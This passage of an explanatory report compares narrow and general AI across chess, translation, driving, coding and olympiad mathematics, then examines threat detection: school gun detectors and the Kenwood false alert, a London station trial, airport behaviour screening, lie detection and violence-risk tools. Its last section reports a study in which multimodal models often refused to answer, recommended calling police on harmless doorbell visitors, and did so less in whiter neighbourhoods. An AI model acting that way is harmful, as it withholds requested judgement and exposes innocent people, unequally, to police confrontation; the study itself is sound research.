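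Contests have a clear standard and are marked by a program, so a narrow system might eventually have won them too. Yampolskiy's kind of programming, where nobody has spelled out the requirements, is more likely to need breadth. A system can be excellent at contests and much less reliable at other computer work. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands.

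### Olympiads and open problems

Few people have called olympiad mathematics AI-complete, but Shapiro applies the term to problem solving in general. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. It took longer than that, but the first computer to do so didn't need general intelligence. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a statement about the laws of logic that had been open since the 1930s, by combining equations according to fixed rules for about eight days.

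The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems worth seven points each. DeepMind entered two specialised systems in 2024. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, using a language model to suggest additions to the diagram, such as a new point or line, and a separate program to work out what followed from them. AlphaProof handled the other subjects by writing proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It was trained on millions of problems, and each proof that Lean accepted made it more likely to try similar steps. Together the systems solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas students get nine hours over two days.

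A year later, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both were general language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the students' time limit. Gemini had also had special preparation, because Google had given it some good solutions to earlier problems and general advice on how to approach them.

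Aristotle, a specialised system that the company Harmonic built to write proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems that summer. An olympiad gold therefore doesn't require a system that can handle subjects outside mathematics. However, Aristotle used a large language model to plan its proofs, so its components were much more general than Deep Blue's.

General models have since solved problems whose answers nobody knew. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.4 solved an open problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. AGI Society notes that an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, which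 Astra then put into a form a computer could check, and warns against crediting one system with what several have done. The warning applies to all five tasks, since different machines did them.

EQP shows that finding a new theorem doesn't by itself need general intelligence. But EQP could only combine equations that people had written for it. Large open problems usually require someone to choose which ideas to bring in from other parts of mathematics. So far, the AI systems that have solved the most famous ones were developed from general language models. It is too early to tell whether a specialised prover could have solved them.

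### Closed tasks and open ones

| Task | What people expected | What did it | Was it narrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A program that could beat anyone would have general intelligence (Hofstadter, 1979) | Deep Blue, 1997 | Yes |
| Translation | No program could match qualified translators (Bar-Hillel, 1962) | Statistical programs for everyday use; language models for the best quality | The statistical programs were; the language models are broad |
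| Driving | It would take a large part of real-world AI (Musk, 2021) | Waymo, in mapped areas with remote help | Mostly, with a component trained using a general model |
| Programming contests | Programming in general is at least as hard as any AI-complete problem (Yampolskiy, 2012) | AlphaCode at the median level, 2022; o3 at gold-medal level, 2025 | AlphaCode was; o3 is broad |
| Olympiad mathematics | A computer would prove an important new theorem by 1968 (Simon and Newell, 1958) | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 for silver, 2024; Gemini, an OpenAI model and Aristotle for gold, 2025 | Some were specialised and others broad |

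Chess is a closed task. Its rules determine every legal move, and a program can tell who has won without human help. Engineers can therefore test each change automatically, and a learning program can practise millions of times. Lean provides the same kind of automatic check for mathematical proofs, and hidden tests provide it for programming contest entries. Narrow systems can make a lot of progress under these conditions, whether or not people find the task intellectually demanding.

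Translation is an open-ended task, because a text can be about anything and there is no automatic way to tell whether a translation is good. The usual shortcut is to measure how closely it matches a human translation, but small changes to the human translation can easily alter the results. *REBEAL* (2026) ranked nine translation systems, then swapped some of the names in the human translations and ranked them again. Two common measures changed the order of 8 of the 36 pairs of systems, although the systems' own translations were the same. Cohere built a model specially for translation but had a general model judge its quality. *North Small Translate* (2026) explains that older measures no longer agree well with human judgements. Broad ability has become useful for judging translations as well as for producing them.

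Driving is partly open-ended. Anything might turn up on a road, but the car can only steer, speed up, slow down or stop, and stopping is often a safe response to something it doesn't recognise. A translator, by contrast, can't skip an unfamiliar sentence. Having few possible actions and a fallback that is often safe may be why a mostly narrow system has done so well at driving.

The systems that learned to do open language tasks, including general search and question answering, became broad in the process. Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. When developers trained larger versions on all kinds of text, the models got better at many other tasks too. This fits Shapiro's idea that language leads to general intelligence, though the systems were useful translators long before they were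 good at those other tasks.

General models may also have won because they have received far more money, data and computing power than most specialised systems. A company that spent as much on a program that only translated might do just as well, but it would have to train the program on text about medicine, law, cooking and football, because people translate texts about all of these. The program would then contain most of what makes a language model broad, even if it were only used to translate.

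The five cases therefore support a weaker version of the necessity argument. Some tasks do seem to need wide knowledge, but none of the five has needed a machine with human-level ability in every area. The cases also show that people are poor judges of which tasks need generality. They thought chess needed it because few people play well, and that following a story about a toy box needed nothing special because nearly everyone can do it.

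The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposes two harder tests in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*. In the first, a robot looks after an old man at home for ten or twenty years. It has to tell a used tissue from a dropped sock, lift him without hurting him, and understand him as he begins to lose his words. If it notices that his pyjamas are wet and he asks it not to tell his children, it has to decide whether to keep the secret. The second test is to plan a hospital's first dialysis ward, including its layout, machines and staff, as though nobody had ever built one.

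Brooks thinks success at either job would guarantee a more general competence than the Turing test requires. Hofstadter's mistake is a reason to be cautious about that claim, and narrow machines could take over parts of the robot's job, such as the lifting. But the whole job is much more open-ended than chess. It has no final score, the man and his family keep changing, and a robot that stopped whenever it was unsure might leave him on the bathroom floor.

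### Where specialised systems still lead

General models haven't made specialised ones obsolete. The best chess player is still a chess engine. Stockfish searches millions of positions a second and uses a small neural network to score them. Even running on a phone, it can easily beat any human. General language models have been far weaker. Google's subsidiary Kaggle held a chess tournament for them in August 2025. o3 won, but Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, guessed that it played at the level of an ordinary club player. Newer models are better at many things, but generating text is a very slow way to search for a move.

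Specialised systems also lead in predicting the structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a complicated shape, and biologists need the shape to understand what the protein does. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 compares the chain with related ones from other species. Two links that tend to change together during evolution probably touch each other in the folded protein. In a blind test in 2020, half of its predictions scored above 92 out of 100, where about 90 is as good as a laboratory measurement. AlphaFold 2 can't hold a conversation, but it largely solved a problem that biologists had worked on for 50 years.

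The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky complained in the 1990s, in a remark quoted by Hayes, that the field had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". But a general system can use such specialized programs. In 2023 researchers connected GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools, including programs that plan how to make a molecule and check whether it is dangerous. The resulting system, ChemCrow, did better at difficult chemistry tasks than GPT-4 did alone. Similarly, a language model that has written a long proof can have it checked by Lean, a program that contains no mathematics beyond the rules it applies but is much less likely than the model to overlook a mistake.

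General intelligence is not always the best way to do a task, even for a system that has it. People have general intelligence and still use calculators. A chess player who wants the best move is better off using the chess engine Stockfish, but a beginner who wants to know why that move is best may learn more from a language model that can use Stockfish.

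## How well do specialised systems pick out threatening people?

Judging threats is the main example in the necessity argument. The task is more like translation than chess, because almost anything about a person might matter and no program can check whether a judgement was right. Several companies still sell specialised systems to warn schools and stations about dangerous people, but most of these systems only look for weapons, which is the easiest part of the job.

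### Four tasks in one

Suppose a man is standing in a railway station with a baseball bat. A security system might try to do any of four things, each harder than the one before:

1. See a weapon. The man has a bat in his hand.
2. Recognise aggressive behaviour. He is swinging the bat at someone.
3. Read intent. He is standing still, but he is waiting for someone he means to hit.
4. Predict later violence. He has no such plan today, but he will attack someone next month.

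One clear picture may be enough for the first task. The second usually takes a few seconds of video, and even then a practice swing can look like the start of an attack. The third depends on facts the picture doesn't show, such as whether there is a match that afternoon or whether the man has just quarrelled with his brother. Even the man may not know the answer to the fourth.

A system that does one of these tasks well may be no use for the others. A police officer can carry a weapon without threatening the passengers, and an unarmed person can push a stranger off a platform.

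### From image to alarm

Omnilert and ZeroEyes, two American companies, sell weapon detectors that use a school's existing security cameras. The detectors work roughly like this:

1. The software takes still images from the video. To a computer, each image is a grid of numbers recording the colour of every dot.
2. A neural network picks out the objects in the image and labels them, for example as a dog, a person or a gun. Its developers have trained it on many pictures of guns and other things.
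3. The network gives each possible gun a score for how closely it resembles the guns in the training pictures.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the system sends the image to a human reviewer.
5. If the reviewer thinks it shows a gun, the system alerts the school, the police or both.

Omnilert's own staff review the images first, and school officials then decide whether to involve the police (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

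Somebody has to choose the detector's threshold. Suppose it examines 100 guns and 10,000 harmless objects. With a high threshold it might flag 80 guns and 10 harmless objects, and with a low one 95 guns and 300 harmless objects. A better network can reduce both kinds of error at once, but changing the threshold can only reduce one by increasing the other.

### Why most alarms are false

The base rate is the share of all cases examined that have the trait being looked for. When it is very low, most alarms will be false even if the system is very accurate. Suppose one person in 100,000 is dangerous, and a system correctly classifies 99% of dangerous people and 99% of harmless ones. If it examines 100,000 people, it will almost certainly flag the dangerous one, but it will also flag 1% of the other 99,999, or about 1,000 harmless people.

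The share of alarms that are correct is the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of dangerous people that the system flags, and f is the share of harmless people that it flags. In the example,

PPV = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.001

so only about one alarm in 1,000 is correct. Raising s to 100% would hardly help, because there is only one dangerous person to catch. The developers would have to reduce f instead. For half of the alarms to be correct, the system could flag only about one harmless person in 100,000, which means classifying 99.999% of them correctly. For nine alarms in ten to be correct, it could flag only about one in 900,000.

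Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of these systems. A system that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% of these people correctly but miss the only one who was a threat.

A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. A reviewer who was also right 99% of the time would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to about 10, and roughly one alarm in 11 would then be correct. But a reviewer who looks at the same blurred picture as the software will tend to make the same mistakes. Examining fewer people also helps. If police used the original system only on people they had been warned about, and one in ten of those was dangerous, about 92% of the alarms would be correct.

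The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how people respond to an alarm. A false alarm wastes a minute if a guard asks someone to open a bag, but it could get someone killed if armed police arrive.

Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland has used Omnilert since 2023. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the system in November 2025 and, according to Matthews, found that Omnilert's monitoring service had filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that then reached the district, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. That is fewer than four for every 10,000 objects flagged.

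The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* took this to mean that 99% of the alerts were false positives. But Matthews points out that some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert about a replica is a false alarm if the aim is to find people who could shoot someone, but a head teacher would probably want to know about it.

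The figures don't show that the software is bad at recognising guns either. The Baltimore Banner reported that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023. If that means 5,000, the software flagged about 125,000 objects in two years. The district counts more than 7,000 cameras, so each one would have flagged something about once every six weeks. A school camera sees a great many phones, bottles and umbrellas in that time. The software must have left nearly all of them unflagged, but almost none of its alarms needed the police.

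### Crisps, a clarinet and metal bottles

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating a packet of Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. The company's reviewers looked at the image, approved the alert and passed it on. A company spokesperson later said the image closely resembled a gun, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*.

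Three school and police officials then reviewed the alert. According to the students' legal complaint, described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the officials recognised the crisp packet and cancelled the alert within two minutes.

The inspector general concluded that the packet alone hadn't set off the alert. The Baltimore Banner quotes the finding that the "perceived threat was based on the student's hand movement", including the hand's position and angle. Allen was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly past his fingers. Matthews adds that its reflective surface contributed. Allen's description, in Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student* (2025), was "two hands and one finger out".

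According to the complaint, the alert had a confidence rating of 90%, but the chance that the object was a gun may have been much lower. Suppose the developers had calibrated the scores on a set of pictures, half of which showed guns. A gun would then be nine times as likely as another object to score 90%. In a place where only one object in 10,000 was a gun, an object with that score would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being one. A reviewer who read "90%" as the chance of a gun would be far too worried.

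Avoiding this mistake may not take general intelligence. A person could have used a lot of context to see that Allen was harmless. Teenagers are often hungry after football, and someone who keeps moving his fingers from an object to his mouth is probably eating. But training the system on more pictures of crisp packets, or giving it a few more seconds of video, might have been enough. General intelligence also didn't prevent the mistake in this case, since Omnilert's human reviewers approved the alert.

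Human review also failed at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, which went into lockdown after ZeroEyes' system flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. According to Jacobs in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, ZeroEyes trained its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm, and its analysts are supposed to confirm each alert before anyone calls the police. Afterwards the principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. If the student was holding the clarinet like a rifle, the mistake by the software and the analysts is more understandable. But someone in the corridor would probably have known that the school had a band, and would still have recognised the clarinet.

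Another kind of detector looks for weapons under clothes or in bags. CurvePoint, a company in Pittsburgh, puts small sensors near a school's entrances to measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and its software looks for patterns it associates with weapons. In March 2026, CurvePoint (2026) announced a contract to cover four doors at a school in Montoursville, Pennsylvania. Its chief executive said the company had built the system "specifically for real-world school settings".

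Hempfield Area High School, also in Pennsylvania, had been testing the system and hoped to make it the school's main detector once it was 95% accurate. But the software often confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) quotes the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, as saying "It's not near 95%." The school switched the system off and kept its existing walk-through detector. CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system* describes this as a delay, and Holtzman was open to testing the technology again. CurvePoint's chief executive blamed "environmental challenges" and said the company wasn't currently supporting any operational deployments.

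Even a system that met the 95% target would have been hard to use in practice. If 1,500 students arrived each morning and the system wrongly flagged 5% of them, staff would have to stop 75 harmless students a day. They would probably stop taking the alarms seriously within a week.

A metal bottle and a gun may disturb radio waves in much the same way, so knowing more about teenagers wouldn't necessarily help the software. A guard can tell them apart at once by opening the bag, which gives a much better view. Hempfield's problem therefore seems to have come at least partly from the sensor rather than from the software's lack of intelligence.

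### Weapons that the system missed

In January 2025 a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed one student, wounded another and then shot himself. Omnilert's system was running but didn't detect his gun. According to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*, the company's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said that the gun "was not visible" to the cameras and that the software had not failed to recognise it.

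Omnilert gave Undark a slightly different account. In *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, a company vice president says there were cameras at the location, but the student hadn't brandished the gun in view of those "running visual gun detection". Omnilert has since advised schools to turn on detection for every suitable camera, where feasible. This suggests that some of Antioch's cameras may not have been running detection.

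In May 2026, an injured student sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. The student alleges that Omnilert knew or should have known that camera position, lighting, and the distance and angle of a weapon could cause the system to miss it. NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company* reports that the student also claims Omnilert mentioned false alerts on its website only after the shooting. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

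If Fraser is right, more intelligent software wouldn't have helped, since a person watching the same screens wouldn't have seen the gun either. But Undark reports that the student had a history of violence and threats, and that the school had recently suspended him for threatening another student with a box cutter. That evidence is relevant to the fourth task, predicting later violence, and a gun detector doesn't use it.

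The company Evolv makes scanners that students walk through at a school's entrance. In October 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through one in his backpack and later stabbed a classmate. The victim's lawyers say that the scanner failed to find the knife and that school staff and police didn't know how to operate it properly. If both claims are true, it will be hard to tell how much of the failure was due to the scanner itself. The district shelved its scanners, which had cost $3.7 million, and bought much cheaper metal detectors, according to Louisville Public Media's *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS’ new weapons detectors* (2023).

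### What people did with the Kenwood alert

At Kenwood, the district's review process had corrected the software's mistake by 7:06 p.m., but police still came. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives most of the timeline, and the complaint adds the time at which police sent officers:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
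| 7:05–7:06 | Three officials review the image and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Five people from the school system and ten from the police had received the original alert. According to the district, only its trained safety staff were supposed to act on alerts, and everyone else received them "for awareness purposes". The principal opened the alert on a phone, watched the video and enlarged the picture. The inspector general found that viewing an alert this way could make someone miss the text message cancelling it, and the principal reported noticing the cancellation only afterwards. According to the complaint, the principal sent a screenshot of Allen to the school's officer, who forwarded it to the police.

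At least six police cars arrived. Officers, several with guns drawn, ordered the four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports that the officers had not seen the cancellation. But a lawyer for the boys said that every officer had a photo of one of the boys holding a packet of crisps. *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* (Kelleher) reports the lawyer's view that people "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment".

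Omnilert said its system had "operated as designed", because it had detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review. This is true of the software, and the review did catch the error, but a school buys the whole arrangement, including the messages people see on their phones. The inspector general advised the district to reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train them twice a year. The district said it had trained administrators before switching the system on, but it had no attendance records to prove it. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also cites the report's finding that the district loses control of the notifications once the police are involved.

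The four boys, who are Black, sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and a court order to stop the schools from using Omnilert until they have proper procedures for checking alerts and passing on cancellations. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the boys, also recommends in *Omnilert* that dispatchers check whether an alert is still active before sending anyone. A simple program could do this, and the check would probably have prevented the confrontation at Kenwood without any improvement in the AI.

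Allen's grandfather believes that the software is more likely to flag Black people. The inspector general found no evidence of bias and noted that the software detects objects and doesn't consider race. But software that doesn't consider race can still make more mistakes about some people than others, for example if dark objects are harder to make out against dark skin in poor light. To find out whether this software does, someone would have to compare its false alarm rates for different groups.

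### Behaviour at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the London Underground, went beyond weapons in a trial at Willesden Green station. From October 2022 to September 2023, software analysed live video from the station's cameras, most of which were ordinary security cameras about 20 years old, and sent alerts to staff. It produced more than 44,000 alerts, including these:

| What set off the alert | Number of alerts |
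|---|---|
| Dodging a fare | over 26,000 |
| Entering a closed-off area | just over 7,000 |
| Standing over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds | 2,194 |
| Sitting on a bench for more than 10 minutes | 1,953 |
| Riding or pushing a bike or e-scooter | 644 |
| Raising one's arms | 66 |
| Carrying a weapon | 6 |

Fewer than one alert in 600 concerned weapons or raised arms, based on numbers from TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*. These numbers include alerts from staged tests.

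TfL had wanted to detect acts of aggression but couldn't, partly because of the training data required. It settled for detecting raised arms, which often accompany aggression. But people also raise their arms to wave or put on a coat, and someone can threaten a stranger without moving at all. TfL also saw the gesture as a way for staff to call for help if they felt threatened and couldn't reach a radio. The station had no reported violence against staff during the trial, so the trial couldn't test how well the system would recognise it.

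To test weapon detection, a police firearms officer carried a machete and a handgun around the closed station. TfL was pleased with the results, given the image quality, and reported no weapon alerts from ordinary passengers. But we can't judge the detection rate from six alerts without knowing how many times the officer walked past a camera. The lack of false alarms is also weak evidence of accuracy, since a detector that rarely goes off will produce few of them.

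The alerts about benches came closest to detecting intent. TfL based some of its time limits on how people had behaved before suicide attempts on the network. Most people who sit on a platform for more than ten minutes are waiting for a friend or reading on their phone, so nearly all of these alerts were probably false alarms. They could still be useful, because the system doesn't need to identify what a passenger intends if a member of staff can easily walk over and ask whether they are all right.

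Several of the other mistakes happened because the software lacked context that staff knew without having to think about it. It flagged parents and children who went through a ticket gate together as fare dodgers, with a surge of alerts when schools opened and closed. It couldn't tell e-scooters from children's scooters. It correctly detected people going through a gate at the end of the platform, but many of them were train drivers doing their jobs.

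TfL dealt with these problems one at a time. It set the system to ignore anyone shorter than the ticket gate who followed someone through, switched off the alerts for scooters, and stopped monitoring one of the platform gates. According to the necessity argument, narrow systems will fail in this way, because new kinds of case will turn up after engineers have dealt with the old ones. But a small station has a limited number of common kinds of false alarm, and a few such changes may get rid of most of them. The argument is stronger for rare cases, such as an actor carrying a stage sword home, and these will cause many of the alarms in a system that looks for threats.

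The cameras and the staff caused other problems. Direct sunlight and shadows disrupted some detection. Because the images were poor, TfL had to mark out areas for most types of alert, and the system was unlikely to detect anything outside them. Supervisors received about 55 alerts a day and acknowledged some of them hours or even days later. TfL eventually set the system to acknowledge any alert automatically after an hour, which tidied up the records but would not have helped someone being threatened with a knife.

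### What do the vendors' successes prove?

Weapon detectors do find weapons. ZeroEyes told Undark it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. Police arrested a student in January 2025 after Evolv's technology led to the discovery of a loaded gun in his backpack. A Baltimore County councilman said the schools and police had shown him cases in which Omnilert "captured valuable information that helped prevent bad outcomes".

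These successes show that the systems can work, but not how often. Detecting a thousand guns would be an excellent result if the cameras had missed only ten others, but a poor one if they had missed 5,000. The total also includes fake guns. ZeroEyes has published little data on its accuracy or false alarms, according to Jacobs, and the Florida district that pays it $250,000 wouldn't say whether the service had ever stopped a real threat.

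Some of the evidence has been misleading. Evolv promoted a report on its scanners as "fully independent" when it had paid for the report. Its executives had also been able to edit findings that showed poor performance on knives, according to Louisville Public Media, which credits the discovery to the trade publication IPVM. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Evolv over allegations of deceptive advertising. The settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims and required it to let schools cancel their contracts.

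Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who has studied visual weapon detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific point of view, but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world. There is little or no evidence that they have prevented shootings. Even a perfect detector might not leave much time to prevent one. ZeroEyes reportedly takes less than five seconds to go from capturing an image to sending officers, but the student at Antioch fired ten shots in 17 seconds. David Riedman, who runs a database of school shootings, said he had never seen one in which the problem was "a lack of notification".

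An independent test of the first task, detecting a weapon, would be fairly simple to design. Testers could carry guns and knives past the cameras at different distances, in different light and partly covered, without telling the vendor when. If the system detected all of 300 weapons, they could be about 95% confident that it would detect at least 99% of weapons in similar conditions. They would also have to count false alarms among ordinary students. To be equally confident that the system wrongly flagged no more than one harmless person in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 people to walk past without a false alarm. A large school district could manage this in a few days.

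Testing the harder tasks would take much longer. Actors can stage a fight, but they may not fight as angry people do, and a system trained on their performances might learn to recognise acting. To test whether a system can detect intent, testers would have to find out what strangers had meant to do. To test predictions of later violence, they would have to wait, and if a school acted on a warning, they might never know whether the student would have hurt anyone.

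## Would general intelligence make judgements of threat reliable?

According to the necessity argument, narrow systems misjudge who is threatening because they lack general intelligence. People have general intelligence and have practised judging one another all their lives, so if general intelligence is what the task needs, they should be good at it.

### Airport officers who looked for fear

In 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began a nationwide programme to pick out dangerous air passengers by their behaviour. By 2012 it had about 3,000 officers doing this at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million. The officers learned 94 signs of stress, fear, deception and the like, and worked in pairs:

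1. They watched the security queue and chatted briefly with passengers, spending less than 30 seconds on an average one.
2. They gave a passenger points for the signs they noticed.
3. If the points passed a threshold, they searched the passenger and their bags, and made casual conversation to find out why the passenger seemed nervous. This took about 13 minutes.
4. If they noticed more signs, or found something like a forged passport, they called the police.

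*Aviation Security* (2013), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, found no good evidence that these signs could identify dangerous passengers. The Department of Homeland Security had reported in 2011 that the officers found high-risk passengers more often than random checks did. Its study compared 23,265 passengers picked for their behaviour with 71,589 picked at random. But the officers knew which passengers had been picked at random, so they may have checked them less carefully. Some airports also joined the study months after others, when different people were travelling.

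A passenger counted as "high-risk" in this study if the officers found a forged document or a seriously illegal item, or if the police made an arrest. Drug smugglers have good reason to be nervous, but an officer who can spot them can't necessarily spot terrorists. Scientists advising the Defense Department had made this point in 2008. They also found no scientific evidence that outward signs of fear reveal what a person intends to do.

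Researchers who studied a similar programme in another country found at first that passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely than randomly selected ones to need further questioning. When they compared the selected passengers with others of similar physical appearance, the difference disappeared. They concluded that the officers had mostly profiled people by their looks.

TSA later cut its list to 36 signs, including how a passenger swallows and how wide their eyes are open, and cited 178 sources in support. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) accepted only three of them as valid evidence, and these covered eight of the signs. Most of the others were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police and industry groups, and screenshots of medical websites. GAO noted afterwards that TSA had performance data for its explosives-sniffing dogs but not for its behaviour programme.

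The officers may still have been useful, because people planning to attack an aircraft are so rare that even a good method might go for years without finding one. But TSA gave thousands of generally intelligent people special training and a list of things to look for, and after ten years it couldn't show that they were any good at finding such people.

### Telling lies from truth

People's ability to detect lies is much easier to test, because an experimenter can tell some volunteers to lie and others to tell the truth. In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined the results of such experiments from 206 documents, with 24,483 judges in total. The judges had no special training or equipment and had to decide as they watched or listened. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the true statements but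 only 47% of the lies.

The average depends on the share of statements that are lies, usually half in these experiments. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of the same results, highlights this and people's tendency to believe what they hear. If only one statement in ten were a lie, the same judges would be right about 60% of the time, because they are better at recognising truths than lies. But only 12% of the statements they called lies would actually be lies.

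Training doesn't seem to help much. GAO cites a 2006 review that found people trained in fields such as law enforcement were no better at detecting lies than people with no training. One reason may be that people look for the wrong signs. In experiments, liars move their hands and feet less, though many people believe they move them more. Fidgeting and avoiding eye contact, two of the most studied signs, are only weakly related to lying.

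The judges in Bond and DePaulo's review did better with lies they could hear than with lies they could only see. GAO also mentions more promising results from some interviewing methods, such as asking questions the other person hasn't prepared for. A liar who has memorised a story about visiting an aunt may hesitate when asked what colour the aunt's front door is. So people may be poor at detecting lies partly because they watch the other person instead of asking questions like these.

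### Predicting violence from a full record

Airport officers had half a minute with each stranger, but psychiatrists and prison staff deciding whether to release someone can spend many hours on the case, with interviews, medical notes and a criminal record. They commonly use one of two kinds of tool. Actuarial tools use a fixed formula to turn the facts into a score. With structured clinical judgement, a professional works through a list of factors, then decides whether the person's risk is low, moderate or high.

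*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples, totalling 24,847 people in 13 countries, whom staff had assessed with the nine most common risk assessment tools. It compared each assessment with what the person did over the next four years or so, on average. The tools for predicting violence had rated 92% of the people who became violent as moderate or high risk, but also 64% of those who did not.

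In a typical sample for these tools, about 32% of people became violent. Out of 1,000 such people, the tools would flag 294 of the 320 who became violent and 435 of the 680 who did not. Only about 40% of the people flagged would be violent. Of the 271 people rated low risk, about 26, or one in ten, would be violent. The tools are much better at finding people who are probably safe to release than at finding people who will be violent. Fazel and colleagues concluded that nobody should use them as the only basis for sentencing, detention or release.

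These results are for moderate and high risk combined, and a stricter threshold would change them. The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who became violent had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would give 1. The median AUC for the violence tools was 0.72.

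Researchers haven't improved on this much since. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools, covering 10,460 people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. For the four tools with enough good data on violence, the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. The highest figure came from the part of one tool that covers only a person's history. The complete tool, which also considers their current mental state and future circumstances, scored 0.69. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra information helped.

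The true accuracy is uncertain, because Ogonah and colleagues judged 49 of the 50 studies to have a high risk of bias. Nearly all the studies also relied on official records of new offences, so a person rated as dangerous who hit someone without the police finding out would count as a false alarm. If a hospital rates a patient as dangerous and then arranges treatment that prevents an attack, the rating also looks wrong.

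The comparison between the two kinds of tool is the most relevant one for the necessity argument. A fixed formula is about as narrow as a system can be, while a professional using structured judgement can consider anything they know about people. Fazel and colleagues found no evidence that either kind predicted better. The formula still needs people with general intelligence to interview the patient, read the file and decide how to fill in the form. But once they have done so, letting a person weigh the answers seems to add little accuracy.

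### General models and doorbell cameras

Language models that accept images have some of the breadth that a gun detector lacks. Their training text covers burglars, delivery drivers and quarrels between neighbours, and they can describe a scene in ordinary words. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested whether this was enough to judge who needed the police.

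The researchers used 928 short videos that people had posted from Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras, each showing one person near a home. Human annotators recorded what the person was doing, and 39% of the videos showed a theft or an attempted break-in. The researchers gave three models up to ten still images from each video and asked, in separate prompts, whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. They repeated each question three times.

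| Model | Said a crime was happening | Said to call the police | Said to call the police when annotators saw no crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 20% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 46% | 39% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12% | 44% | 43% |

GPT-4 often refused to answer, and its figures exclude those refusals. Claude recommended calling the police almost as often for harmless visitors as for criminals. Other things being equal, it was less likely to recommend calling them for someone breaking into a car than for someone waiting at the front door. GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in neighbourhoods with more white residents, even though they weren't given the videos' locations.

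Each model usually gave the same answer when the researchers repeated a question. But in 77% of the videos compared, Claude and GPT-4 disagreed about whether to call the police, and Claude and Gemini disagreed in 65%. So a system can be very consistent without being a reliable judge of threats.

The researchers call it "norm inconsistency" when a model reports no crime but still recommends calling the police. This isn't always a mistake, since someone who watches a stranger try every car door in the street might reasonably call the police before anything has gone missing. *AI could lead to inconsistent outcomes in home surveillance* (Zewe, 2024) reports Jain's suggestion that companies had restricted what the models could say about crime. Such restrictions could also explain the low numbers in the table's first column.

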